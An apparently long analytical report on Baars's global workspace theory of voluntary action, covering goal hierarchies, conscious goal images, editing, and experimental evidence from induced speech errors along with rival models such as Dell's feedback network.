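Baars uses the example of a child who has homework but wants to play to describe how the strength of goals might affect a conflict. The two goals are rivals at the same level, but playing comes to mind automatically, while the child has to keep bringing the homework to mind. A deeper goal, such as winning a parent's approval or avoiding an older sibling's ridicule, can lead the child to choose the homework, though the struggle may start again after each break.

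### How a higher goal ends a failing subgoal

In the library example, if the book isn't on the shelf, the student can still look for it elsewhere. If he can't get it at all, he may find the information in another book. If nobody has the information, he may have to change the project, and if the project fails, Baars says, he may end up selling life insurance. Each time a goal fails, the goal above it remains and provides the basis for a new subgoal.

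Baars explains surprise in a similar way. An event that violates a context breaks it up into its specialized processors, and the disruption spreads down to any contexts that depend on it. A missing book disrupts very little, but if the student runs out of money for his doctorate, most of his plans for the next few years have to change.

A higher goal can also stop a subgoal that hasn't definitely failed, as when a person gives up searching for a word because it no longer seems worth the trouble. Baars gives no rule for when to stop, so his account can't predict how long anyone will persist. It does allow for such a rule, such as an economist's rule that the person should stop when the expected benefit of searching for another minute no longer outweighs the time and effort.

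### Lasting goals and the self

In chapter 9 of his book, Baars takes up James's distinction between the "I", which observes and acts, and the "Me", the self as a person knows it. He identifies the I with the most lasting levels of the Dominant Context Hierarchy, which include both conceptual and goal contexts. The Me is the self-concept, or what a person believes about himself. These beliefs tend to be much simpler than the self they describe.

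A person can't observe the "I" directly, so Baars looks at what happens when it breaks down. In depersonalization, people feel unreal or seem to watch themselves from a distance. The American psychiatric manual of the time estimated that 30 to 70 per cent of young adults had experienced a mild form. In psychogenic fugue, a person suddenly leaves home, takes on a new identity and can't recall the old one. Both often follow severely stressful events, such as combat. Baars argues that these events violate a person's deepest aims and assumptions. Everything else depends on these aims and assumptions, so all of the person's experience may change, and recovery may be slow because the person has to rebuild them.

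This fits the symptoms, but so would almost any theory in which severe stress disturbs the mind. Baars also defines the self as the system whose violation people spontaneously experience as a loss of self, so he can't use that loss to show that the deepest goals are the self unless he has a separate way to measure how deep a goal lies. Depersonalization is also a difficult case, because many people who have it keep their jobs, look after their children and want what they wanted before. Baars could reply that a conceptual context has changed, such as the assumption that one's body is one's own. The disorder would then be evidence about that part of the self, not about lasting goals.

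The link between goals and the self matters for the rest of the theory because Baars defines a voluntary action as one consistent with the Dominant Goal Hierarchy. This definition explains why people regard most of their actions as their own but disown a slip of the tongue. But a smoker who has resolved to quit may still walk to a shop, buy a packet and light a cigarette. He can't call this a slip, even though it conflicts with one of his lasting aims.

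If the hierarchy contains only the goals that dominate at that moment, smoking the cigarette is voluntary, but the resolution plays no part in making it so. If the hierarchy also includes the resolution, smoking the cigarette is involuntary, which seems wrong. James's drunkard raises the same difficulty. Baars can allow for conflict between goals, but he needs to say which goals an action must agree with to be voluntary.

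### Motives and executive functions

In *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, Baars and Franklin (2003) extend the hierarchy. They say that motives and emotions can be viewed as goal contexts, and that executive functions work as hierarchies of goal contexts. Executive functions are the processes that plan actions, switch between tasks and hold back unsuitable responses.

The second proposal addresses an old problem with the theory of working memory, the small amount of information that people keep in mind while using it. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's influential model, a "central executive" directs one store for words and another for images. Critics complained that the executive was a little person in the head, whose own decisions needed explaining. Baars and Franklin replace it with a series of steps that choose, organise and carry out goals. In IDA, Franklin's program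 for assigning sailors to new posts, a "behavior stream" serves as the goal hierarchy. When no existing stream suits a situation, the program builds a new one over several cycles.

This is an improvement if the steps can do the executive's work without another decision-maker behind them. The claim about motives is easy to accept, since hunger sets a future state to reach. The claim about emotions is harder to accept because, although fear comes with the goal of escaping, it is unclear what future state grief represents. A grieving man may want the dead person back while knowing that nothing he does could make this happen. Baars and Franklin list the claim about emotions among the theory's assumptions and don't argue for it.

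### Plans, schemas and levels of intention

Psychologists had described layered goals long before Baars. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a unit called TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". A person hammering a nail tests whether the nail sticks up, hits it if it does, tests again, and stops when it is flush with the wood. The hitting contains smaller loops for raising and lowering the hammer, and the whole loop may belong to a plan for building a shed.

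TOTE specifies more exactly than Baars's account when a successful action ends. But a loop that tests only for success would keep hitting a bent nail forever, so a higher plan must be able to stop it. TOTE also describes nesting mainly as an order of operations, whereas Baars wants to explain how several goals can affect one operation, as they do when the nurse speaks.

Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed in the 1980s that people carry out familiar activities through schemas, which are stored routines such as making coffee or driving to work. A schema activates smaller ones, and competing schemas inhibit each other until one is selected, a process they called contention scheduling. A separate supervisory system intervenes when the task is new or dangerous, or when the person has to resist a habit. It strengthens or weakens schemas but does not control movements directly.

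Baars's account has much in common with this one, but he thought that theories of this kind didn't explain why action systems would compete for a channel of limited capacity. He proposed that a goal needs the workspace to broadcast a message that recruits other processors and subgoals. This explains why new tasks need consciousness more than practised ones, whose processors have already been recruited.

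The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie divides intentions into three levels, which she set out most fully in 2008. On Monday a woman may form a distal intention to visit the dentist on Thursday. On Thursday, a proximal intention fits the plan to her surroundings, such as opening this particular door now. A motor intention then shapes her grip on the handle, too quickly for her to be conscious of most of it. The distal intention stays active after the later ones begin, so she can still notice if she has gone to the wrong building.

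Pacherie's levels differ in timescale and in how they represent the action, whereas Baars distinguishes levels mostly by presupposition, so his hierarchy can have any number of them. Her scheme suits the nurse's sentence better in one respect, because it doesn't require treating control of the voice and concern for the patient as the same sort of goal. Baars can make a similar distinction by leaving the details of movement to specialized processors, but he also lists loudness among a speaker's goals. This leaves the boundary between a goal context and the processors that serve it unclear.

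### A network that makes coffee without goals

All these accounts rest on the assumption that because people's activities are organised in layers, their goals are too. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) questioned this inference. They trained a recurrent neural network, in which the activity at each moment depends partly on the activity just before it, to make coffee and tea. At each step, the network received information about the objects in front of it and in its hand and had to produce the next action. They gave it no unit that stood for "make coffee" or "add sugar".

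The network learned both tasks. Its internal activity reflected what it had done and which drink it was making, so it produced the right action even when the objects looked the same. When Botvinick and Plaut added a little random noise to this activity, the network made slips like those of distracted people, such as putting cream in tea. With more noise, its actions became disorganized, much like those of some brain-damaged patients.

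The network design has an advantage when the same subtask varies with its purpose. For example, someone may take one spoonful of sugar in tea and two in coffee. If making both drinks uses a single stored schema for adding sugar, the schema needs extra information about the drink. The network can easily handle the two cases differently because its patterns of activity for them can be similar without being identical.

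Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied with arguments and further simulations. They concluded that behaviour as flexible as people's requires explicit, hierarchically organised goals and schemas that help to cause it. In their model, several schemas can serve one goal. A person who finds the sugar bowl empty can therefore open a packet, or skip the step if somebody else has already sweetened the coffee. A network that has only learned which actions follow which has no obvious way of identifying the bowl and the packet as serving the same purpose.

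Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, answered that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of the model for its basic theory. A recurrent network can in principle learn much more than this one did. But that defence narrows the disagreement. If a better network could treat the bowl and the packet as interchangeable, its activity would contain something that functioned as a goal, even if no single unit represented it. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* makes the related criticism that the original network could not account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour, and proposes that networks should learn from reward instead.

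This dispute is less of a problem for Baars than for Cooper and Shallice. His goal context is a coalition of processors, which could be a pattern spread across a network. His theory also doesn't require a stored goal to direct each step of a habit. In Baars and Franklin's account, each action in a highly practised sequence triggers the next through a strong association, without another conscious broadcast. Making coffee every morning may therefore be a poor test of his theory, which relies on goals most when a routine no longer fits the situation.

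*A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine procedure to new circumstances. It also found that what people did next depended on more than how often steps had occurred together. This is evidence against the idea that people rely only on a record of past sequences, though it doesn't show that they have a full hierarchy of goals.

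An experiment by Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) favours the network. They had people make coffee repeatedly and interrupted them often. Interruptions in the middle of a subtask caused more slips at the next decision point than interruptions at the end. The network predicts this because its information about the wider task becomes weaker in the middle of a subtask, when the next step doesn't depend on it. Baars would expect the higher goal to be safer, since he says it survives when something disrupts a lower one. He could reply that the participants never forgot they were making coffee, and only lost their place.

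Later brain research further supports the idea that goals have separate levels. In 2011 José Ribas-Fernandes, Botvinick and others asked people to play a game in which they drove a truck to collect a package and then deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a place further from the truck, but the whole journey stayed the same length. The players' brains responded to these jumps. Someone tracking only the final goal would have had no reason to react, so the players must also have been tracking the subgoal of reaching the package.

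In 2009, David Badre and colleagues tested patients with frontal lobe damage. Damage towards the front affected decisions that depended on more abstract rules, while damage further back affected simpler choices. Patients who had trouble at one level also tended to have trouble with more abstract tasks, but not with more concrete ones. This supports a hierarchy of control, but the difficulties spread upwards, whereas Baars expected disruption to spread downwards. The two can be reconciled if abstract control has to work through concrete control, while a simple response doesn't need an abstract rule.

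## How a conscious goal image starts an action

A goal hierarchy constrains what a person does, but it doesn't start each action. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Baars (1988) proposes that a brief conscious image of the goal does so. In his account, unconscious processors handle everything in an action except four conscious parts: the image of the outcome, perhaps a competing image, the fiat or "go" signal, and the sensations that come back from the action.

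Baars divides the theory into five hypotheses.

1. Conscious goal image: a fairly simple, momentary conscious image of the goal initiates every action. The image is often visual, but it can be a sound, a touch, a taste or a smell.
2. Competing elements: other events can drive the goal image out of consciousness. These include other conscious images and also intentions, which have no sensory qualities.
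3. Executive ignorance: the processes that set goals have no routine access to the details of how the muscles reach them.
4. Action fiat: the moment when a person becomes willing to act may be conscious, especially if its timing isn't routine.
5. Default execution: a goal image tends to produce its action whenever it meets no effective competition.

Baars calls default execution the other side of the competing elements hypothesis and says he names it separately for emphasis. But it is a much stronger claim, because it adds that an unopposed image needs no further command to start the action. Many psychologists would accept that a competing thought can stop an action, but someone could accept everything about competition and still reject default execution.

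### From a question to a spoken word

Baars illustrates the hypotheses by asking his readers for two names for the flying dinosaurs that lived millions of years ago. (Pterosaurs weren't strictly dinosaurs.) One of his answers is "pterosaurus", a word rare enough that many readers will have it on the tip of the tongue for a moment. The table follows one reader from the question to the spoken answer. Baars describes most of the sequence, but the constraints in the last three rows are this report's application of his theory to the example.

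| Stage | Conscious content, which the workspace broadcasts | Systems that respond | What the goal context constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The request for a name | Memory processors begin a search | The reader's willingness to go along with the book's demonstrations keeps him on the question |
| Wrong word | "Tyrannosaurus" | Systems for word meaning and word length compete against it | Only a word that fits the question will do |
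| Right word | "Pterosaurus" | The speech processors combine into one unit | The reader means to say the answer, not just to think it |
| Waiting | The word, and perhaps the signal to speak | Timing processors hold the word back and then release it | When to speak |
| Speaking | The sound of the word | Systems that control the lips, tongue and vocal cords | Loudness, speed and pronunciation |
| Feedback | "Ptero ... ptero ... pterosaurus" | Systems that repair pronunciation | How the finished word should sound |

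Here one conscious event, the question, starts a search of memory, and another, the recalled word, starts the movements of speech. James's theory explains the speech quite well, because the reader has made similar sounds before and heard the result, so an image of the sound can lead to the movements. It explains the search badly, because the question describes the missing word without resembling it and isn't a memory of anything the reader once did. Baars therefore needs processors that can interpret a goal as well as respond to a familiar cue. He says that the real "intelligence" of the system lies in these processors, but he doesn't explain how they interpret goals.

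According to Baars, once "pterosaurus" is conscious, the reader suddenly notices that his mouth has begun to pronounce it. Not every conscious word has this effect, since people reading silently are conscious of thousands of words and say almost none of them aloud. Baars accounts for this when he applies default execution to the example, by adding a condition that his original statement lacks. The person must have a compatible goal context, which here is the intention to say the matching word.

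The condition is sensible, but it leaves the roles of the image and the intention unclear. An ideomotor theorist will say that the image starts the action and the intention merely permits it, while a critic can say that the intention starts the action and the image only determines which word is spoken. The reader's experience would be the same either way. Baars concedes that the example makes the theory intuitively plausible without proving it.

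### The go signal

A reader can also have "pterosaurus" ready and wait to be told to say it. If goal images lead to action by default, waiting needs more explanation than speaking. Baars suggests that processors sensitive to timing inhibit the prepared word until the right moment and then lift the inhibition. On this view, the fiat is the lifting of the inhibition, which recalls James's comparison with the release of a spring. Baars can also use this inhibition to address James's troublesome case of the person who attends fully to an act, is about to do it, and still hesitates.

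Baars thinks people are conscious of the fiat only when the moment to act isn't automatically predictable. Someone speaking fluently, for example, doesn't consciously consent to each word. Baars's evidence that the fiat can be conscious is that people can say in advance when they are going to act.

Baars illustrates the separation between preparing and acting with P. H. Greene's 1972 description of a cat looking at a mouse. The angles of the cat's head and neck adjust the motor centres in its spinal cord, so that when the brain issues the command to jump, the jump goes in the right direction. The cat has to set its posture before it leaves the ground, because corrections based on feedback would come too late. This is good evidence that preparation and release are separate stages, but it doesn't support the idea of a brake. Greene's cat jumps because its brain sends a command, and a theory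 of default execution is supposed to need no such command.

### Why a crude image is enough

The sounds "ba" and "pa" differ by a tiny delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. English speakers produce this difference all day, but very few could say what it is. If the speech processors already contain the timing, the conscious image can leave it out, which helps because conscious capacity is limited.

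The image can even leave the intended action ambiguous. Baars asks his readers to turn the book upside down, which they could do by rotating it or by flipping it over. Some notice the ambiguity and others just turn the book. Readers probably don't toss it in the air or sweep it round in a graceful arc. They keep their place, adjust their posture to the shifting weight, and may take account of anyone who is watching. Hardly any of this needs to become conscious, because the goal context and the processors determine it together. A problem without a routine solution, such as how to turn the book without spilling coffee, does tend to become conscious.

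Baars finds some support for this in speech, where people pause at points of high uncertainty, though he grants that the pauses don't prove that more is conscious at those points. In *Why volition is a foundation issue for psychology* (1993), which restates the theory, he kept the idea that conscious access is necessary only at the nonroutine choice points of an action and that unconscious processes handle the rest.

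Because the image carries so little of the detail, many different images can start the same act. A person may walk to the kitchen after imagining a peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwich, last night's leftovers, a dirty stove or the smell of gas. One image can also lead to different acts, because the processors respond to it according to the circumstances. Someone who imagines a sandwich while lost in the desert may instead look harder for food and water.

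Baars uses this point to explain a finding that embarrassed psychologists around 1900. When they asked trained observers to describe their mental images, the images varied enormously from one observer to another. In his view, the psychologists were wrong to expect a single image for walking or talking, and the variety is not evidence against the ideomotor theory.

This defence makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter who can't say beforehand which image should precede a walk to the kitchen can't count the wrong image as a failure. Baars allows that an image may seem irrelevant and still lead to an appropriate action. To derive a prediction from the theory, the experimenter has to supply the image. Baars proposes telling a hypnotised person to imagine, on cue, how the room looks from a standing position. The person should then tend to stand up, though nobody has suggested standing,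 and electrodes on the postural muscles could detect movements too small to see. The worry about hypnosis applies here too.

Baars describes details returning to consciousness while he typed. He normally didn't notice individual keystrokes. But when his computer was printing at the same time, letters appeared on the screen long after he had struck the keys, and he felt as if he had to push each one into place. He infers that a goal context includes an expectation of how long an action should take, and that people feel effort when it takes longer. The delay also makes the goal image easier to notice and remember, so people become more aware of acting voluntarily.

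Experimenters could test this by varying the delay. But it seems a poor account of the effort that interested James. The drunkard struggles because he wants the drink, whether or not anything is delayed.

### Learning from the result

Baars adds feedback to the "pterosaurus" example as a sixth item, beyond the five hypotheses. A speaker who hears himself say "ptero ... ptero ..." has no conscious access to the systems that control his tongue, but the workspace broadcasts the sound of the stumble, and those systems can correct it. The choice of word and the sentence around it remain intact, so the repair can start from those higher levels.

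Baars's most striking evidence comes from biofeedback, in which people see or hear a signal that tracks activity in their own bodies. When people hear the activity of a motor unit (a single nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls) through a loudspeaker, they can gain control of it within half an hour. With more training, some have learned to play drum rolls on one. Nobody knows how they do this. Baars compares the process to finding a child lost in a large city. The parents first look around the home and the school. If that fails, they broadcast a message to every inhabitant, and only those who recognise the child respond.

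The comparison explains why a broadcast would be useful when nobody knows where the relevant system is, but it skips a step. A shopkeeper who has seen the child knows that the message concerns him, whereas a group of neurons must somehow become linked to a sound that it happened to cause. Trial-and-error learning could form this link, and Baars notes that some researchers treat biofeedback as operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action affect how likely it is to be repeated. However the link forms, the experiments show that conscious results can help people gain control of an action, but not that an image of the result starts the action afterwards.

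### Decisions as contests between coalitions

Most of the choices built into an action were made long ago. A child may have to think about saying "ask" instead of "aks", but an adult no longer considers the alternative. New choices can arise when somebody offers a dessert or a job, when hunger begins, or when two lasting goals conflict, such as wanting to control other people and wanting them to like you.

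In Baars's model, the workspace then broadcasts the alternatives, to act or not to act, simultaneously or in quick alternation. Specialized processors support one or the other, as if voting. A goal that stays in the workspace longer recruits more processors, which help to keep it there. Eventually one goal image lasts long enough without its rival to recruit the systems that can carry it out. Baars means this as a model of intuitive decisions. It leaves out the conscious thoughts about the options that a person also has when working through a list of pros and cons.

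The model has trouble explaining how the contest begins, a problem Baars calls the threshold paradox. A message needs the support of other processors to enter the workspace, but it needs the workspace to reach them. An unknown artist has the same trouble, since galleries want proof of public interest and the public can't take an interest in work it hasn't seen. Baars suggests two possible solutions. A message may pass through smaller workspaces, reaching more and more processors before it becomes fully conscious. Or every candidate message may be broadcast globally, but too briefly for the person to report it. He thinks the evidence available in 1988 wasn't enough to decide between them.

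If rejected options also enter the workspace briefly, a goal the person would never endorse might set off a well-practised movement before anything stops it. Baars explains slips in much the same way.

A goal can also prevail by outlasting competing goals, as the thought of getting up does for James's man in bed. Baars adds that people can strengthen a new goal by tying it to an old one. For example, someone asks himself whether his wish to survive means he must jog four miles a day, and politicians justify new taxes by appealing to national security. Even a specious connection will work if it keeps the goal in mind long enough for the person to act.

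Baars also concludes that it is very important to have the last word in an inner argument. The last thought leads to action because no competing thought follows it. He extends this to beliefs, which he defines as ideas that people could dispute in their own stream of thought but don't. Someone with a closed belief system has a ready answer to every objection, so an objection is never the last thought.

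It is easy to tell which thought had the last word only after the person has acted. Suppose a man on a diet thinks "I really shouldn't" and then eats the cake. The last thought he can report opposed what he did. Baars could say that an image of the cake followed that thought, too briefly for the man to remember, and Baars does believe that goal images can be that brief. But if he can always appeal to an unreportable image, his claim about the last word is a tautology.

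An experimenter could make the claim more testable by controlling when deliberation ends. People could deliberate between two snacks until a tone sounded at an unpredictable time, then immediately take one and report what they had been thinking when they heard the tone. If Baars is right, that thought should predict the choice even among people with the same general preferences. People's reports may be biased towards the snack they chose, so it would be better to influence their thoughts as well, perhaps by showing a picture of one snack just before the tone.

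### Could any case refute the theory?

Baars admits that the case for his hypotheses is "not air-tight". Mental workload rises briefly just before people act, which fits the idea that they have a conscious goal at that moment, but any last-minute preparation might have the same effect. Imagining an action sometimes improves performance as much as physical practice does, which shows that images can affect a skill without showing whether they trigger the action. Baars also mentions the Chevreul pendulum, which seems to swing in response to thought alone, but says the theory needs much more support than such demonstrations can give. He acknowledges Benjamin Libet's argument that people may become conscious of an action only after the brain has begun it.

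Default execution also has a logical problem that better evidence of this kind wouldn't solve. Under default execution, a conscious goal leads to action unless it meets *effective* competition. If we infer that competition from the fact that the person didn't act, the theory becomes circular and can fit any behavior. James's version has the same weakness. Baars also requires a compatible goal context, which adds another way to explain away an idea that doesn't lead to action.

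The best reply is that experimenters can change the competition separately from the action. If they add or remove a competitor and predict the effect beforehand, they don't have to infer the competitor from the result.

Baars's *Empirical evidence for a global workspace theory of voluntary control* describes an experiment that comes close to this. In 1975 Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay induced people to swap the first sounds of paired words. Swaps that produced real words, such as "barn door", were much more frequent than swaps that produced nonsense, such as "gad boof". Baars explains that an unconscious check for real words competes against the nonsense. The experimenters then used only nonsense pairs, some of which would turn into real words if the speaker swapped the sounds. With no real words in the task, the check had no purpose, and the difference in frequency disappeared.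 When the experimenters mixed some real words back in, the difference returned to its previous level.

The experimenters changed the supposed competitor by changing the surrounding items, so they didn't merely infer it from the slips. But they had no direct evidence that anything was blocking the nonsense slips. Dell and Reich's computer model, in which activation spreads back and forth between sounds and words, also produced more real-word slips than nonsense slips, even though it contained no check. Baars replies that a whole criterion dropping out and coming back doesn't seem to fit this type of model. That is a fair point against the simplest version, though a network might give less weight to its word level when the task contains no words.

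The two explanations predict different changes. Nonsense slips should become more common if a block has gone, whereas real-word slips should become rarer if words have lost a boost. Either change could remove the difference between the two rates, so researchers have to look at each rate separately.

Baars also reports a bodily sign of competition. When a word pair invited a sexual slip, as "lake muv" does, people showed a marked electrical response in the skin even if they avoided the slip. An experimenter could use such a response as evidence that something had opposed the plan, without relying on the failure to act. But a person may notice the hidden phrase and be aroused by it without ever having planned to say it. Baars also states in his book that correct speech produced no such response, which is hard to reconcile with a response to slips that people avoided.

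Baars proposes more direct tests, in which a distraction removes the competition. In one, the experimenter would provoke people into turning "yam doo" into "damn you", and distract them immediately after the slip began. If the distraction lifts their inhibitions, more of them should swear at the experimenter. In another, the experimenter would give a hypnotised person an itch that would be embarrassing to scratch, and then see whether distraction makes the person scratch it.

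A distraction takes up the workspace, so by Baars's own theory it could push out the goal image as easily as the objection. He could then explain a negative result by saying that the distraction had removed the goal image instead. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to fix the timing in advance, so that the distraction came after the image had recruited the speech muscles but before the objection had taken hold. That would require separate estimates of how long each process takes.

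Successful experiments of this kind would answer the charge that the competing elements hypothesis is circular, because they would show that adding a competitor suppresses an action and removing it allows the action to occur. They would provide weaker evidence for default execution, since the absence of one known competitor doesn't guarantee that an image is unopposed, and an action that follows may still have needed a command. The most informative result would be no activity in the relevant muscles when a person holds a vivid image of an action, has every reason to perform it, and shows none of the usual signs of competition. A defender who insisted that a hidden competitor must have stopped the action would make the theory circular again.

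## How competing ideas block an action, and why blocking fails

According to Baars, any processor that detects a flaw in a goal image may compete to drive the image out of the workspace before it recruits the muscles. He calls this editing. It requires no separate censor, because the broadcast that recruits systems to carry out an action also reaches systems that can detect problems with it.

The Oxford don William Spooner is supposed to have said "our queer old dean" when he meant "our dear old Queen". The words are real, their order is grammatical and he pronounced them properly, so only the systems that deal with meaning and the speaker's purpose could have detected the error. The strongest competition usually comes from goals that already dominate the workspace, but Baars thinks there is no fixed limit to the systems that can act as editors, detecting a problem and blocking the action.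 Even something a speaker never planned for, such as a fly darting into his mouth, will stop him as he is about to speak.

Baars uses this idea to define a voluntary act as one whose conscious parts were tacitly edited before the act began. If a sane man plans a murder for weeks and then commits it, everyone assumes that he thought about prison and his victim's suffering and went ahead anyway. A slip, by contrast, is an act that editing would have changed if there had been time. The automatic parts of an action, such as a typist's finger movements, were edited when the typist was learning them.

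The definition fits poorly with fast acts that nobody regrets. A man who grabs a falling cup has no time to consider objections, yet he would say he caught it on purpose. Baars could reply that no objection would have come up even with more time. But then the act is voluntary because it agrees with the man's goals, and editing is only the usual way to ensure that agreement.

### Wanted and unwanted automatic acts

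Baars argues that volition is a real psychological question by comparing acts that look alike to an observer but differ in whether the person controls them. He divides the involuntary acts into automatic ones, which serve the person's goals, and countervoluntary ones, which the person would have stopped. The table gives some of his pairs.

| Involuntary act | Baars's classification | Voluntary counterpart |
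|---|---|---|
| A skilled typist's keystrokes | Wanted | The same keystrokes while learning to type |
| A change in heart rate | Wanted | The same change under biofeedback |
| A spontaneous smile | Unwanted | A polite smile |
| A slip of the tongue | Unwanted | Repeating the slip for a friend |
| A stutter | Unwanted | Stuttering on purpose |

It seems wrong to call most spontaneous smiles unwanted. Baars also gives a better definition, that any automatic act becomes countervoluntary as soon as the person resists it. Reading is useful to someone who wants to know what a sign says, but a nuisance to someone trying to look at the letters without reading them. The process is the same in both cases, and only the person's goal differs.

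### The race between acting and editing

Baars explains slips as a race between starting an action and stopping it. Both times are measured from the appearance of the goal image. Execution time ends when the action starts, and editing time ends when competition strong enough to stop the action begins. A faulty act slips out when its execution time is shorter than its editing time.

Baars gives no figures, so the values below are invented. In this example, execution time and editing time vary independently from one occasion to the next, each following a bell curve, with standard deviations of 60 and 80 milliseconds respectively. The difference between the two times then has a standard deviation of √(60² + 80²) = 100 milliseconds.

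| Faulty act (invented values) | Mean execution time | Mean editing time | Share that slips out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 600 ms | 350 ms | Under 1% |
| Practised | 300 ms | 350 ms | 69% |
| Practised, after a deliberate pause | 500 ms | 350 ms | 7% |

Editing finishes an average of 250 milliseconds before the novel act, so the person nearly always stops in time. It finishes an average of 50 milliseconds too late for the practised act, but random variation still lets the person stop in time about three times in ten. Pausing for 200 milliseconds restores most of the person's ability to stop the practised act.

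In this example, practice speeds up execution but doesn't affect editing. Baars thinks practice also harms editing, because a practised goal image becomes so brief that other systems have little time to respond to it. He cites a 1982 study by Pani in which people became less conscious of the visual images they used to solve a problem as they practised it. He assumes that such images only become briefer, but concedes that they might disappear from the workspace entirely.

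Gordon Logan and William Cowan published a similar race model in 1984 for an experiment in which people press a key when a letter appears but must hold back if a tone sounds. By varying when the tone comes, experimenters can estimate how long stopping takes, typically a little over 200 milliseconds in young adults. This is good support for the idea of a race, but people in the experiment stop in response to a tone, whereas Baars's processors have to detect the flaw without such a signal.

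Detecting a flaw in an action may be harder than stopping the action. In 1982 Logan asked skilled typists to stop when they heard a tone, and they usually stopped within a keystroke or two, even in the middle of a word. Skilled typing is highly practised, so practice alone doesn't make an action too fast to stop. Typists probably fail to block many errors because they notice them late or not at all.

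The race model fits longer mistakes even less well. Baars quotes an absent-minded error collected by the psychologist James Reason, in which a person with a dentist's appointment went to the doctor's instead. The journey must have taken minutes, so editing can't have been just a fraction of a second too late, and it may never have begun. Baars also applies the model to habitual smoking, but a smoker who has resolved to quit has several minutes to put the cigarette out and often thinks of doing so. His objection comes in time but is too weak to stop him. The race model explains editing that comes too late, but the theory needs another explanation for editing that is weak or absent.

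The model works best for speech, where researchers can time people's corrections. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, review measurements of how long speakers take to break off after starting a wrong word. The times cluster around two peaks about 500 milliseconds apart, the first at around 140 milliseconds. It should take speakers 350 to 400 milliseconds to hear their own error, recognise it and stop. A speaker who says "v-horizontal" must therefore have begun to detect the error before he made a sound. In Baars's terms, editing came too late to keep the wrong word from starting but early enough to cut it short.

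### Slips on demand

Most of the evidence for editing comes from slips that Baars and his colleagues deliberately provoked. *Self-monitoring and feedback* (Nooteboom and Quené, 2008) describes the method. A participant silently reads word pairs on a screen at about one a second. Several pairs, such as "dove ball", "deer back" and "dark bone", begin with D and then B. Then "barn door" appears, followed by a signal to say the last pair aloud, and now and then the participant says "darn bore". Participants never know which pair they will have to say, so they have to prepare each one.

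The method is inefficient. In the experiments that Nooteboom and Quené surveyed, participants completely swapped the first sounds on 0.8% to 8.2% of test trials. The highest figure comes from one of the 1975 experiments in which Baars, Motley and MacKay compared real-word and nonsense slips. With so few slips to study, researchers have often grouped different kinds of error together, including errors that the speaker broke off halfway.

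In a 1986 experiment, Gary Dell, who developed the main rival to the editing theory, varied how long people had to respond. The counts come from Nooteboom and Quené's survey.

| Time allowed | Real-word swaps | Nonsense swaps | Complete swaps as a share of 880 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 21 | 18 | 4.4% |
| 700 ms | 14 | 12 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 ms | 5 | 2 | 0.8% |

Doubling the time cut the slips by more than four-fifths. The race model predicts this, but so does any theory in which people make more mistakes when they hurry. A more specific prediction is that extra time should reduce nonsense slips proportionally more than real-word slips, because a check for real words would have more time to work. The share of slips that were real words did rise, from 54% to 71%, but the slowest condition produced only seven slips.

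Another method leads people to swap whole phrases. They read a sentence such as "She touched her nose and picked a flower", then either repeat it or reverse the order of the two actions, depending on a signal. Unsure which order to use, they sometimes begin "She picked her nose". Baars reports that slips became rarer, and sometimes disappeared, when they would have been ungrammatical, false, embarrassing or otherwise against some rule. He takes the variety of rules as evidence that many different systems can edit a plan, though he gives no rates for each type. One of his examples, "The teacher dismissed the myths", may be rare simply because it is hard to say.

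Other conditions made slips more common. People said "bad goof" by mistake more often after reading "terrible error", and they made more slips such as "feel down" when experimenters had put them in a low mood. Men made more sexual slips when the experimenter was an attractive woman.

The result with the attractive experimenter is awkward for Baars, because a sexual remark is especially inappropriate in front of her, so editing should have blocked more of those slips. He can say that her presence strengthened the sexual plan more than the objection to it, but he could have explained a fall in sexual slips just as easily by saying the reverse. To predict whether these slips will increase or decrease, he needs to measure the two strengths separately.

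### Editing or feedback?

In Dell's network model, sounds pass activation back to every word that contains them, so the model needs no check for real words. If the first sounds of "barn door" change places, activation from the words "darn" and "bore" strengthens the error. Nothing in memory supports "gad bame" as a slip for "bad game", so it is less likely to form. On Baars's account, nonsense errors form as often as real-word errors, but people catch more of the nonsense ones before speaking.

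Nooteboom and Quené point out that interrupted slips can help separate the two accounts. If feedback alone is responsible, real words should outnumber nonsense among both interrupted and completed slips. If speakers check for real words, they should catch nonsense more often, so nonsense should be common among the interrupted slips. Nooteboom and Quené combined the results of eight experiments and found 234 real-word errors and 132 nonsense errors among completed swaps, compared with 172 and 177 among interrupted swaps.

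Real words therefore have no advantage among the interruptions, where they are about as common as nonsense. This is roughly what would happen if feedback produced more real-word errors and a check then caught more of the nonsense. However, the pattern varied a good deal between experiments, and nobody can count the errors that speakers repaired silently.

Nooteboom and Quené then ran two experiments. In the first, 102 people at Utrecht University had 900 milliseconds to say each pair before a buzzer sounded. The nonsense items differed from the real-word items only in how the words ended, so the comparison was fairer than in much of the earlier work. Nooteboom and Quené conclude from the pattern of errors in the two experiments that both feedback and editing contribute.

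Baars's strongest argument against feedback was that the check for real words seemed to stop when all the items were nonsense. If it did, people should have made more nonsense slips. Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen (2005), in *The lexical bias effect is modulated by context*, found problems in the 1975 method and repeated the comparison. They confirmed that the advantage of real words depends on context, but found that it disappears because people make fewer real-word slips.

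They propose that feedback gives real words an advantage from the start, and that editing then adapts to the task. A person who has been saying only nonsense has reason to distrust a real word, so he suppresses it. This account replaces Baars's explanation of the ordinary advantage for real words, but it fits his wider theory quite well, because the standard people apply depends on what they are currently trying to do. A network that gave less weight to words could produce the same result, but Dell's feedback is supposed to be automatic, so someone would have to explain what changes the weight.

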